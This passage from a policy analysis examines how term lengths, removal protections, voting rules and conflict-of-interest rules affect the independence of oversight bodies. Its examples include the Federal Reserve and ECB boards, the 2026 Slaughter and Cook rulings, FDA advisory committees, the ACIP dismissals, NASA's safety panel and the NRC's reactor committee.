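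A president who appoints a majority of the board may still not control it. Obama first appointed Powell, and Trump made him chair but later attacked him for keeping rates too high. The Senate can also refuse a nominee. Yellen's old seat stayed empty for more than four years, partly because Trump's nominee, Judy Shelton, could not win enough votes. That left the seat for Biden to fill.

ECB board members have much shorter legal terms than Fed governors but have tended to stay longer. By the end of 2025, 16 people appointed for eight years had left the Executive Board. Ten had served the full term, and the average for all 16 was about 6.8 years. Another four members, all on the bank's first board, had shorter terms to stagger later vacancies, and all four completed them.

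Eight years may be a more realistic time to stay in one job than 14. ECB members who leave early also can't count on a like-minded government to choose their successor, because no single government makes the appointment.

National politics still affects who serves on the ECB's board. When Mario Draghi became president in 2011, Italy had two of the six board members and France had none. The French government wanted the other Italian, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, to resign. Neither the French nor the Italian government could legally dismiss him, but he left at the end of that year, about 17 months before his term ended, and a Frenchman joined the board.

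### How long should a term be?

One economic argument for long, overlapping terms doesn't assume that board members are wiser than politicians. Waller made a version of it as an academic in *Policy Boards and Policy Smoothing* (2000), two decades before he became a Fed governor. The paper considers two parties that want different policies and an election that either might win. If the winner sets policy directly, policy changes sharply whenever power changes hands, and businesses and workers have to plan without knowing which policy they will get. If the parties instead appoint board members whose terms outlast the government, an election changes policy less.

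Suppose one party's appointees want an interest rate of 3% and the other's want 5%. If a seven-member board sets the rate at the average of its members' views, replacing one party's appointee with the other's moves the rate by 2/7 of a percentage point, or about 0.29. A president who fills two seats in four years can move it by at most 0.57 points. With actual tenure of six years, between four and five seats open every four years, and the president could move the rate by as much as 1.3 points.

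If each side instead votes for its own rate and the majority wins, replacing three members changes nothing, and replacing the fourth moves the rate by the full two points. Staggered terms therefore make changes smaller on a board that compromises but only delay them on a board that votes in blocs.

Waller and Carl Walsh (1996) had already asked how long a central banker's term should be, in *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*. A longer term reduces how often an election result can change policy. But the public's preferences also change, and a central banker with a very long term may end up following what voters wanted a decade ago.

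A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the trade-off. Suppose that every new appointment imposes a one-off cost a, from the uncertainty about whom the next government will choose. Suppose also that a member matches public opinion on the day she starts, and that opinion then drifts at random, so that the cost of the mismatch grows by b each year. Over a term of T years, the average cost per year is

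a/T + bT/2

The first part falls as the term gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest when

T = √(2a/b)

An eight-year term is therefore best if a is 32 times b, and a 14-year term only if a is 98 times b. Someone who favors 14 years must believe that appointments are about three times as disruptive, relative to drifting opinion, as someone who favors eight does. The calculation also assumes that members serve the whole term. If they leave after six years, setting the legal term at 14 has very little benefit.

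Mihov and Sibert (2006) modeled the reputations of committee members in *Credibility and Flexibility with Independent Monetary Policy Committees*. Members in the model have the same reason to be strict on inflation early on that Hansen and McMahon later looked for in British votes. Mihov and Sibert concluded that an independent committee can keep inflation fairly low without following a rigid rule, and so can still respond when the economy gets into trouble.

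This works only if members expect to benefit from a good reputation. Being strict at the start makes a governor's policymaking easier in later years, but a governor who plans to leave after two years will see little of that benefit. She may still want future employers to think well of her.

In all three models, independence mainly serves to keep inflation low and policy predictable, and everyone can eventually see what inflation was. The models don't cover a committee whose mistakes may never become visible.

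### Do countries that replace governors often have more inflation?

The law on a central bank can promise independence that its governor doesn't have. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, therefore measured both for 72 countries, using data from 1950 to 1989. They scored each central bank's legal independence and counted how often its head changed. (In most countries the "governor" is the head of the bank, not one of several board members as at the Fed.)

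Central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, governor turnover was a better predictor than legal independence, with higher turnover associated with higher inflation. Argentina replaced its governor almost once a year, while governors in Iceland served more than 30 years on average.

The researchers suggested that a central bank is probably not very independent once turnover exceeds about 0.2 to 0.25 a year, or an average tenure of less than four or five years. Governors who serve so briefly are on roughly the same cycle as politicians. By this measure the Fed looks very stable, since its chair changed only four times between August 1987 and the end of 2026, or about 0.1 times a year. Turnover across its whole board is about 0.17 a year, which is much closer to the threshold.

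However, low turnover doesn't prove that a governor is independent, because a governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades.

The link between turnover and inflation also doesn't show which caused the other. A government might cause inflation by replacing a governor who refuses to print money with one who will. Or inflation might come first, for instance from a jump in oil prices or a collapsing currency, and the government might dismiss the governor to deflect voters' anger. A coup or a debt crisis could also cause both. All three would produce the same pattern across countries.

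Cukierman and colleagues tested whether turnover or inflation came first and found signs that each influenced the other. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) studied dismissals in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* and found that higher inflation made a governor more likely to lose the job. De Haan and Kooi (2000), in *Does Central Bank Independence Really Matter?*, found that turnover was related to inflation only when they included countries with very high inflation. We can therefore infer little from the turnover rate alone about an ordinary change of governor in a reasonably stable country.

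Vuletin and Zhu (2011) improved on it in *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One*, which separates governors who left before the end of their terms from those who left on time, and successors who were allies of the government, such as former ministers, from those who weren't. Inflation rose when an ally replaced a governor early, but other changes of governor did not have the same effect.

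This finding is more convincing than the raw turnover figures. If inflation simply caused governments to sack governors, early replacement by an outsider should be associated with high inflation too. The finding isn't conclusive, because a government in serious trouble may be especially likely to want an ally. But it suggests that turnover does the most damage when the appointer both creates the vacancy and fills it with an ally.

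### When the Fed began to publish its transcripts

Secure terms are meant to let members speak freely, but what members say may also depend on who will read it. Events at the Fed's interest-rate committee in 1993 provided an unusual test of this. Staff had been recording the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that nobody kept the recordings. In October, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that transcripts of past meetings existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

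Members had spoken for years without expecting publication, and afterwards knew outsiders would eventually read every word. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared the two periods using software that sorts speech into topics by which words tend to appear together. They applied it to the meetings Greenspan chaired between 1987 and 2006.

Speech could have changed in the 1990s for many reasons other than publication, so the researchers measured how much new members' speech changed and subtracted the change among experienced members. Publication should affect new members most because they have more of a reputation to build, while a change in the economy should affect all members.

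Theory predicts two effects that pull in opposite directions:

- **Discipline.** A member who knows that others will judge her work prepares more carefully.
- **Conformity.** She also avoids saying anything that might make her look foolish, and so stays closer to the accepted view.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat found that when the committee discussed the economy, which members could prepare for, newer members covered more topics and referred more to data. When it moved on to setting interest rates, they joined in less, asked fewer questions and sounded more like Greenspan.

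To judge which effect mattered more, the researchers measured influence by whether other members later took up the topics a speaker had raised. New members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation was larger than the harm from conformity.

That conclusion is less certain than the finding that there were two separate effects. Colleagues may pick up a topic because it is well researched and safe, and the measure leaves out useful objections that nobody raised. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew their discussions would be published.

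The people whose speech changed included governors with 14-year terms. The president couldn't easily dismiss them, but they still cared what future readers, colleagues and employers would think. The ECB deals with this by publishing accounts of its meetings that don't name the speakers, which also makes it harder for a national government to punish its own country's governor for a vote.

### Slaughter and the end of a 90-year rule

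All these arrangements assume that a member keeps her seat until her term ends. That assumption became much weaker in the United States on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided two cases on the president's power to dismiss officials.

The first concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and by law the president could dismiss them only for cause. Soon after returning to office in 2025, Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited no cause under that law, but told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

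In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with Trump by six votes to three. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it on his behalf. The FTC's commissioners use that power because the agency writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to restrict their dismissal.

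That decision had been the legal foundation for the American regulatory commission, the model many writers on oversight start from. The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The statutes still set staggered terms, but the Court in *Cook* described a term without protection from dismissal as "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor", meaning that it limits only how long a member may stay.

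In *Slaughter*, the Court did not fully define executive power, so the position of a body that only investigates or advises is less clear than the FTC's. The Court also did not decide whether Congress can still restrict the removal of judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, or of lower-ranking officials whom an agency's leaders appoint.

Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence over a commission. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could require a quorum, or more than a simple majority to act. If such a rule counted every seat, including vacant ones, a president who fired the opposition's members would leave the commission unable to act, though this would deter him only if he wanted it to act.

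### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The second case began on 20 August 2025, when William Pulte, the head of the federal housing agency, published a letter accusing Fed governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. The letter alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loans. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and on 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denied the accusation and sued.

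If Cook's dismissal had succeeded, her replacement would have given Trump's appointees a majority on the seven-member board. Three of the governors in September 2025 (Waller, Bowman and the newly arrived Stephen Miran) were already his appointees.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Cook, but on limited grounds. It held that Congress may protect Fed governors from dismissal at will, because the Fed follows the tradition of the national banks founded in 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not control. Before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence against her and tell her how and by when she can respond. A written exchange can be enough. Courts can review the president's decision and keep the governor in office during the review.

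The last of these points may matter most in practice. The government had argued that a wrongly dismissed governor should wait until her case ended and perhaps receive back pay. Under that approach, a president could have replaced her vote for years through a dismissal that turned out to be illegal.

| | *Trump v. Slaughter* | *Trump v. Cook* |
|---|---|---|
| Can Congress protect these officials from dismissal at will? | No | Yes |
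| What must the president do first? | Nothing | Explain the charge and let the governor answer it |
| What remains open? | How far the rule reaches beyond agencies like the FTC | What counts as cause, and whether the claims about Cook are true and serious enough |

The Court rejected both sides' definitions of "cause". The government wanted it to include any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness, and Cook wanted to restrict it to poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post. The Court said only that the threshold is "substantial" and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. A court should ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. This resembles the distinction Vuletin and Zhu drew between dismissals that were followed by higher inflation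 and those that were not.

The majority also worried about the effect on governors who are never dismissed. If any past mistake could serve as a pretext for dismissal, a governor would think about that when deciding how to vote. A long term makes this worse. Cook had more than 12 years left when Trump tried to fire her, so she stood to lose far more than a member in the last year of a short term.

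Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions and thought the Court should not yet have ruled on the Fed's constitutional position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). From the other side, Justice Elena Kagan had argued in an earlier case that the Fed's independence rests on the same foundations as that of other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). If they are right, the exception for the Fed may be less stable than its supporters hope.

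### A second attempt

The Court allowed Trump to try again to dismiss Cook if he followed the proper steps, and he called the ruling "strictly procedural". In August 2026 the White House wrote to Cook that he was considering dismissing her. It set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to advise on whether there is cause. All three members are officials in Trump's administration, including Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser.

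On 17 November, Cook refused to attend the committee's hearing unless the White House changed the process. The hearing was by then due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, objected that Hassett's comments on the case showed he had prejudged it, that Cook would have to hand over her documents immediately but would see the White House's only seven days before the hearing, and that nobody had told her what legal standard the committee would use, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. The White House had warned that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" if she stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

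Cook was still a governor more than a year after Trump first tried to remove her, and since the June ruling he can't replace her without giving reasons that a court may examine. Kitty Richards, a former Treasury official, therefore seems too pessimistic in telling Semafor in *View* that the ruling "did very little to protect the Fed". But the ruling doesn't stop the president from choosing who hears the charges, and it will protect governors little if judges accept whatever cause his committee finds. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) similarly concluded that presidents could still fire governors with a more careful legal case.

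By contrast, governments can't remove a member of the ECB's Executive Board. The bank's own governing bodies must ask the Court of Justice to retire her and show that she has committed serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions for the job.

National central bank governors have a similar protection. In 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption authorities barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the head of its central bank, from carrying out his duties. The Court of Justice annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not given it enough evidence of serious misconduct. The judges did not decide whether he was guilty, and Latvia remained free to prosecute him.

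## Drug and vaccine advisory committees

Unlike Federal Reserve governors, who set interest rates themselves, the outside experts who review new drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can only advise. But they question companies in public and vote on the record, so researchers have thousands of votes they can use to study conformity and financial bias. The federal vaccine committee provides evidence about dismissal, because the official who appoints its members dismissed all of them at once in June 2025.

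### Outside experts vote and the agency decides

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the FDA that the drug works and is safe enough. In difficult cases the FDA can consult one of its roughly 30 advisory committees. The committee hears from the company, questions its evidence and votes on matters such as whether the agency should approve the drug.

The FDA makes the final decision and may reject the committee's advice. For drugs, it also has complete discretion over whether to hold a meeting, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*. Officials can therefore avoid a vote they expect to be awkward.

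GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that the two committees reviewing opioids each have 11 core voting seats, including one for a consumer representative. Each may also have a non-voting industry representative, who is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner said he would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed.

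Standing members serve overlapping terms of up to four years. The health secretary, the assistant secretary for health or the FDA commissioner appoints them, usually after a public call for nominations. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, allows the commissioner to remove a member only for good cause, which includes missing too many meetings and "a demonstrated bias that interferes with the ability to render objective advice". The bias provision could be dangerous for dissenters, because a commissioner who dislikes a member's votes also judges whether she is biased.

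The FDA can also appoint temporary members for a single meeting, and it relies on them heavily. It invited an average of about 29 members to each of the 17 meetings on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. The two opioid committees have at most 24 members between them, including industry representatives, so on average at least five of those invited to each meeting must have been temporary.

Temporary members bring expertise on the drug in question, but they lack the protection of a fixed term. The FDA chooses them when it already knows the question, and it may also know their views on it. A temporary member who wants to keep serving also needs a new invitation after every meeting, whereas a standing member needs reappointment only once every four years.

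### When a member has a stake in the result

Before each meeting, members fill out a form disclosing any investments, contracts, grants and other relationships connected with the topic. They must include the financial interests of their spouses and dependent children. FDA staff rely on these forms and don't check them against other sources. If staff find a financial conflict, the member normally stays out of the meeting.

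The FDA can grant a waiver to let a member with a conflict of interest take part. It must decide either that its need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict, or that the member's interest is too small to affect their judgement. In January 2025 it granted a waiver to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, noting that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

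The FDA must publish a waiver, with its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting. It uses a separate authorisation, which it doesn't publish, for relationships that only look like a conflict of interest, such as a close friendship with someone at the company. The next table uses GAO's figures, in which recusals include members who chose to withdraw.

| Committees | Invitations to members | Recusals | Financial waivers |
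|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids, June 2018 to May 2025 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Cancer drugs, June 2018 to September 2024 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| Other drug committees, June 2018 to September 2024 | 1,893 | 66 (3.5%) | 27 (1.4%) |

Cancer stands out, perhaps because so many cancer specialists work on company trials. But outsiders can't judge whether the FDA treats similar members alike. The agency withdrew its guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts in 2019 and hadn't published a replacement by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance.

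### Do members copy each other's votes?

Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, in seating order. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on one question said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In 2007 the FDA, worried that members were following each other's votes, introduced simultaneous electronic voting. Members now explain their votes only after the system has locked the votes in.

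In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2021), Newham and Midjord used the change in voting procedure to measure herding, in which a member votes against her own reading of the evidence because of earlier votes. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from meetings between 1996 and August 2014. Members voted in sequence on 375 questions and simultaneously on 438. Members were unanimous on 48% of the sequential questions but only 29% of the simultaneous ones.

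Agreement alone doesn't prove herding, since good evidence should lead independent experts to the same answer. Newham and Midjord separated the two like this:

1. Simultaneous votes show how much members agree when they can't see each other's choices. The researchers used them to help estimate how accurate members' own readings were and how much proof members wanted before voting yes.
2. Under sequential voting, the exact order of the votes matters. If members follow a run of yes votes more often than their own readings would predict, the model attributes the excess to herding.
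3. The researchers then simulated the same members voting under both rules and counted the votes that changed.

About 48% of members were willing to be swayed by earlier votes, but only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes. A member who is willing to follow usually doesn't need to change her vote, because the earlier votes either agree with her own view or are too evenly split to outweigh it.

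A simplified example shows how few earlier votes can sway a member. Newham and Midjord estimated that a member's own reading was wrong about 20% of the time, and that members voted yes if they saw at least a 58% chance that yes was right. If yes and no start out equally likely and all readings are equally strong, each reading in favour multiplies the odds of yes by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each reading against divides them by 4. A member who takes earlier votes at face value counts each one as another reading.

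| Votes she has heard | Her own reading | Chance that yes is right | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20% | No |
| One yes | No | 50% | No |
| Two yes | No | 80% | Yes |
| None | Yes | 80% | Yes |
| One no | Yes | 50% | No |

Two yes votes are enough to make a member abandon her own doubts, but because members are slightly cautious, one no vote is enough to make her abandon her support. The next voter hears her vote but learns nothing about what she really thought.

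A small share of herd votes can make a committee look much more certain than it is. In the researchers' simulation of questions with even starting odds, sequential voting raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%. The 9% estimate depends on a model that leaves out the hours of discussion before a vote.

### What simultaneous voting changed

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines that discussion in 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices between 1999 and 2016. It finds a similar fall in unanimous votes, from about 45% to 26%, but attributes most of the fall to broader discussion. After the change, members raised more varied topics, directed more of their questions to each other and shared the speaking time more equally. Once the researchers controlled for the variety of topics, the estimated effect of the voting rule fell by more than half and was no longer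 statistically significant.

Their explanation is that a member who can't hear her colleagues' votes before casting her own has to find out what they know beforehand. On this account, herding plays a smaller role than in Newham and Midjord's model, although both accounts support simultaneous voting.

The same research found that a smaller share of the drugs that committees recommended after the change later left the market or received the FDA's most serious warning. This is encouraging because most research on committees can't show whether their decisions improved. The finding is less certain than the fall in unanimity, since the FDA also came under stricter conflict-of-interest rules in 2007 and newer drugs have had less time for problems to appear.

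The older paper *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* points the other way. It studied a panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whichever voting rule the panel used, while simple herding should produce the opposite. But the study included only votes with at least one dissent, which excluded the unanimous votes where herding would have been strongest.

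Newham and Midjord estimated that 55% of temporary members were willing to follow earlier votes, compared with 38% of regular members. First-time members were especially likely to vote with the majority of votes already cast. Regular members also interpreted the evidence more accurately. Longer service seems to have made members more willing to disagree, as at the Bank of England, where experienced members dissented more often.

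Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues found more agreement on device panels that had more biostatisticians (*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, 2022). They recommend including enough people who are likely to dissent.

Simultaneous voting can probably reduce herding more than new members can. By Newham and Midjord's estimates, if the FDA replaced every temporary member with someone like its regular members, 38% of them would still be willing to follow earlier votes. A simultaneous vote leaves no earlier votes to follow, and the FDA doesn't have to replace anyone. However, members can still defer to a famous colleague who has already given an opinion in the discussion.

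### Ties to one company and ties to several

Herding involves members influencing each other, but a financial tie can bias even a member who votes alone. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, compared the votes and declared interests of 1,379 drug committee members between 1997 and 2011, covering 15,739 votes from 379 meetings.

She separated members with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. Her results are odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of members without ties. The last column converts them into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

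| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The ten-percentage-point gap between members with no ties and those tied only to the sponsor matches the figure she later gave at a conference, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*.

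A member with a single corporate client has more to lose by annoying it than a member who advises five companies has by annoying one of them. That would explain the pattern, but so would the way companies choose their advisers. A firm may invite an expert onto its board because she already believes in its drug, in which case she might have voted the same way without being paid.

Pham-Kanter's results don't prove that ties to several companies are harmless. The odds ratio of 1.16 wasn't statistically significant, and it is compatible with either no bias or a moderate one. Her practical conclusion is sensibly more cautious. She told Relias Media, "Not all ties are alike," and warned that a simple count of ties would exclude good advisers along with bad ones.

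Later evidence is less clear. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of studies published up to November 2024, likewise calls the evidence on committee members mixed. The evidence is much stronger for members of the public who testify at meetings. Those with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of speaking in the drug's favour. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their interests but doesn't require it.

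Patient and consumer representatives have received less attention. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (October 2026), Kanter and Mankowitz examined how often these members were active in groups that take money from drug companies. A patient advocate may have no personal income from a drug company and still work for a charity that depends on company funding.

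### What strict conflict rules cost

Congress tightened the rules in 2007 by capping the number of waivers the FDA could grant and lowering the cap every year. The number of waivers fell, but the FDA struggled to recruit members. About five years later, Citeline's trade report *Conflict Over Conflicts* said the agency was still missing its targets for filling vacant seats, especially on drug committees. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

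The members who did serve may also have had less expertise. An earlier version of Cooper and Golec's paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reported that the 2007 law led to a sharp drop in members' average expertise. Companies want advice from the leading researchers on a disease, so a rule against company ties will exclude many of those researchers.

Many FDA advisory committee members would like the agency to use more experts with conflicts of interest, according to Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. The survey went to 1,654 current and former members, and 414 replied. The respondents know the problem well, but some would benefit from looser rules.

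Temporary members can fill the gap, and Citeline's *US FDA Looks To Assure Advisory Committees' Subject Expertise* predicted that FDA reforms would bring more of them. Newham and Midjord estimate that temporary members are the most likely to follow others, so strict conflict rules could indirectly make a committee more conformist by increasing its reliance on them. Simultaneous voting reduces that risk.

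### Seventeen dismissals in one day

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. It advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which sets the official schedule. The health secretary appoints ACIP's members, normally for overlapping four-year terms.

If those terms were evenly spaced, about four of the 17 seats would open each year, and a new secretary would need a little over two years to appoint a nine-member majority. But the Biden administration had made 13 of the appointments in 2024, so most of the seats would not open again until 2028.

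Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, became health secretary in February 2025. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. He justified this by citing their financial ties to drug companies, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags On*. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, a group Kennedy used to chair. His department also said in its announcement that without the dismissals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

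Critics replied that members already had to declare their interests and abstain from votes that affected them. Kanter and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members with a declared conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. A conflict is also a reason to exclude only the member who has it. The FDA's committees recuse members individually, and Kennedy could have dismissed individual members over their ties and kept the rest.

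Some of Kennedy's supporters make a different argument, which can't be rebutted with statistics about money. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who often sues over vaccines, writes in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members cared almost entirely about promoting vaccines and very little about safety. In his view, the problem was a shared outlook. A secretary who believed this could have waited for vacancies, or rejected the committee's advice and explained why. Replacing the members instead allowed Kennedy to present a change of policy as the advice of an expert committee.

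Staggered terms didn't slow Kennedy down, because he could dismiss ACIP's members without waiting for their terms to end. Members of federal advisory committees generally serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, unless a law or regulation gives them more protection. ACIP's members had no equivalent of the for-cause removal rule that has kept Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve. Most of them still had long terms to serve, which gave Kennedy a reason to dismiss them.

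Kennedy named eight new members two days later and added others over the following months. The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and for COVID-19 vaccines. The committee also lost the experience of all 17 former members at once, whereas replacing them on an even schedule would have taken about four years.

### The courts and the empty committee

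The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a balanced membership, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside the new committee's votes. He also blocked the CDC's January cut to the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

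On balance, the law gave some protection that staggered terms had not. But that protection came nine months after the dismissals. Murphy's order did not reinstate the 17 former members, and it left ACIP without enough members to issue recommendations.

The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees, so the committee's earlier votes will remain set aside even if the government wins. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one judge couldn't tell what authority the order rested on.

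The two sides blame each other for the delay. The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, argued that any new appointments would end up in court again. In June the medical groups had accused the health department of stalling the case for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. Siri, who supports the dismissals, points out that the department could have appointed a different committee at any time after March but didn't.

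On 30 October the CDC invited nominations for new members. The appeal was still pending in mid-November. By then, three meetings had been cancelled since the March ruling, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a commentary sympathetic to Kennedy. ACIP last met in December 2025, and its next meeting is due on 24 February 2027.

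## Space and nuclear safety panels

NASA once removed most members of its outside safety panel after the panel warned that the space shuttle needed more money to stay safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, relies on a committee of part-time experts and on inspectors who work at each nuclear plant every day. Like these inspectors, the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit in autumn 2026 spend their days among the people whose work they judge.

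### NASA's panel before the loss of Columbia

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1967, after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. The panel advises NASA's administrator on the safety of the agency's operations, facilities and staff. By law it has up to nine members, and up to four of them may be NASA employees. The administrator appoints members for six-year terms.

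If those terms expired at even intervals, an administrator would need a little over three years to appoint five of the nine members. But the law didn't protect members from dismissal, so an administrator could replace them sooner.

After the panel warned about the shuttle's budget, NASA removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants, according to Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa*, which summarises a New York Times report from February 2003. Some of those removed said the agency wanted to suppress their criticism, and Bernard Kauderer, a retired admiral on the panel, was so upset that he quit. NASA admitted that it had forced people out, but said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger and more skilled members.

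NASA removed a majority of the members at once, soon after an unwelcome report, which gave those who remained good reason to think that p, the chance of losing a seat by dissenting, was high. NASA may have really wanted new skills, which is an ordinary reason for turnover, but it could have brought them in as terms expired.

In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had chaired the panel, still warned Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. The panel's warnings had mostly concerned money and the shuttle's long-term condition, so the dismissed members might not have prevented the accident if they had stayed.

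### The whole panel resigns

The accident's investigators and members of Congress then criticised the panel for lacking influence, FlightGlobal reported. In September 2003 all nine members of the panel and both its consultants resigned. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote to NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, that the resignations would give him and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission", according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003).

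The members resigned for different reasons. *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003), a brief report on spacetoday.net, mentions one who called leaving the "honorable thing" because it gave O'Keefe more freedom to act. Others were frustrated that NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough.

Axon's overseers resigned over a plan that the company could still cancel, whereas NASA's panel left seven months after the accident, with no particular decision to reverse. Its departure let O'Keefe, the official it advised, choose a whole new panel. He announced nine members and a new charter on 18 November, according to NASA (2003). Filling every seat took him about eight weeks, compared with the six years it would have taken to wait for evenly spaced terms to end.

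New members were an odd remedy for the panel's lack of influence, because if NASA had ignored good advice before, it could do so again. O'Keefe said the agency was returning to the "original concept" of the panel, but the panel's role remained advisory. It probably helped more that, since 2005, the law has required the panel to send its annual report to Congress as well as to the administrator, so its warnings about money go directly to the people who set NASA's budget.

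The panel still reviews NASA's human spaceflight programmes. Its chair in 2025 was Susan Helms, a former astronaut and retired Air Force general. In September 2025 another member, Paul Hill, said at a public meeting that the SpaceX lander NASA planned to use for a 2027 Moon landing could be years late. Members can evidently still contradict NASA's plans in public, though NASA doesn't have to change those plans.

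### A reactor committee that the law requires

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is older than NASA's panel. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a group that the Atomic Energy Commission set up in 1947. In 1957 Congress required the committee to review every application for a power reactor and to make its reports public. It has advised the NRC since the mid-1970s, when that agency took over reactor licensing.

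Because the law requires the committee to review applications, the NRC can't license a new power reactor without hearing from it, though the NRC can still reject its advice. Drug advisers lack this protection, since the FDA can avoid an awkward vote by not calling a meeting.

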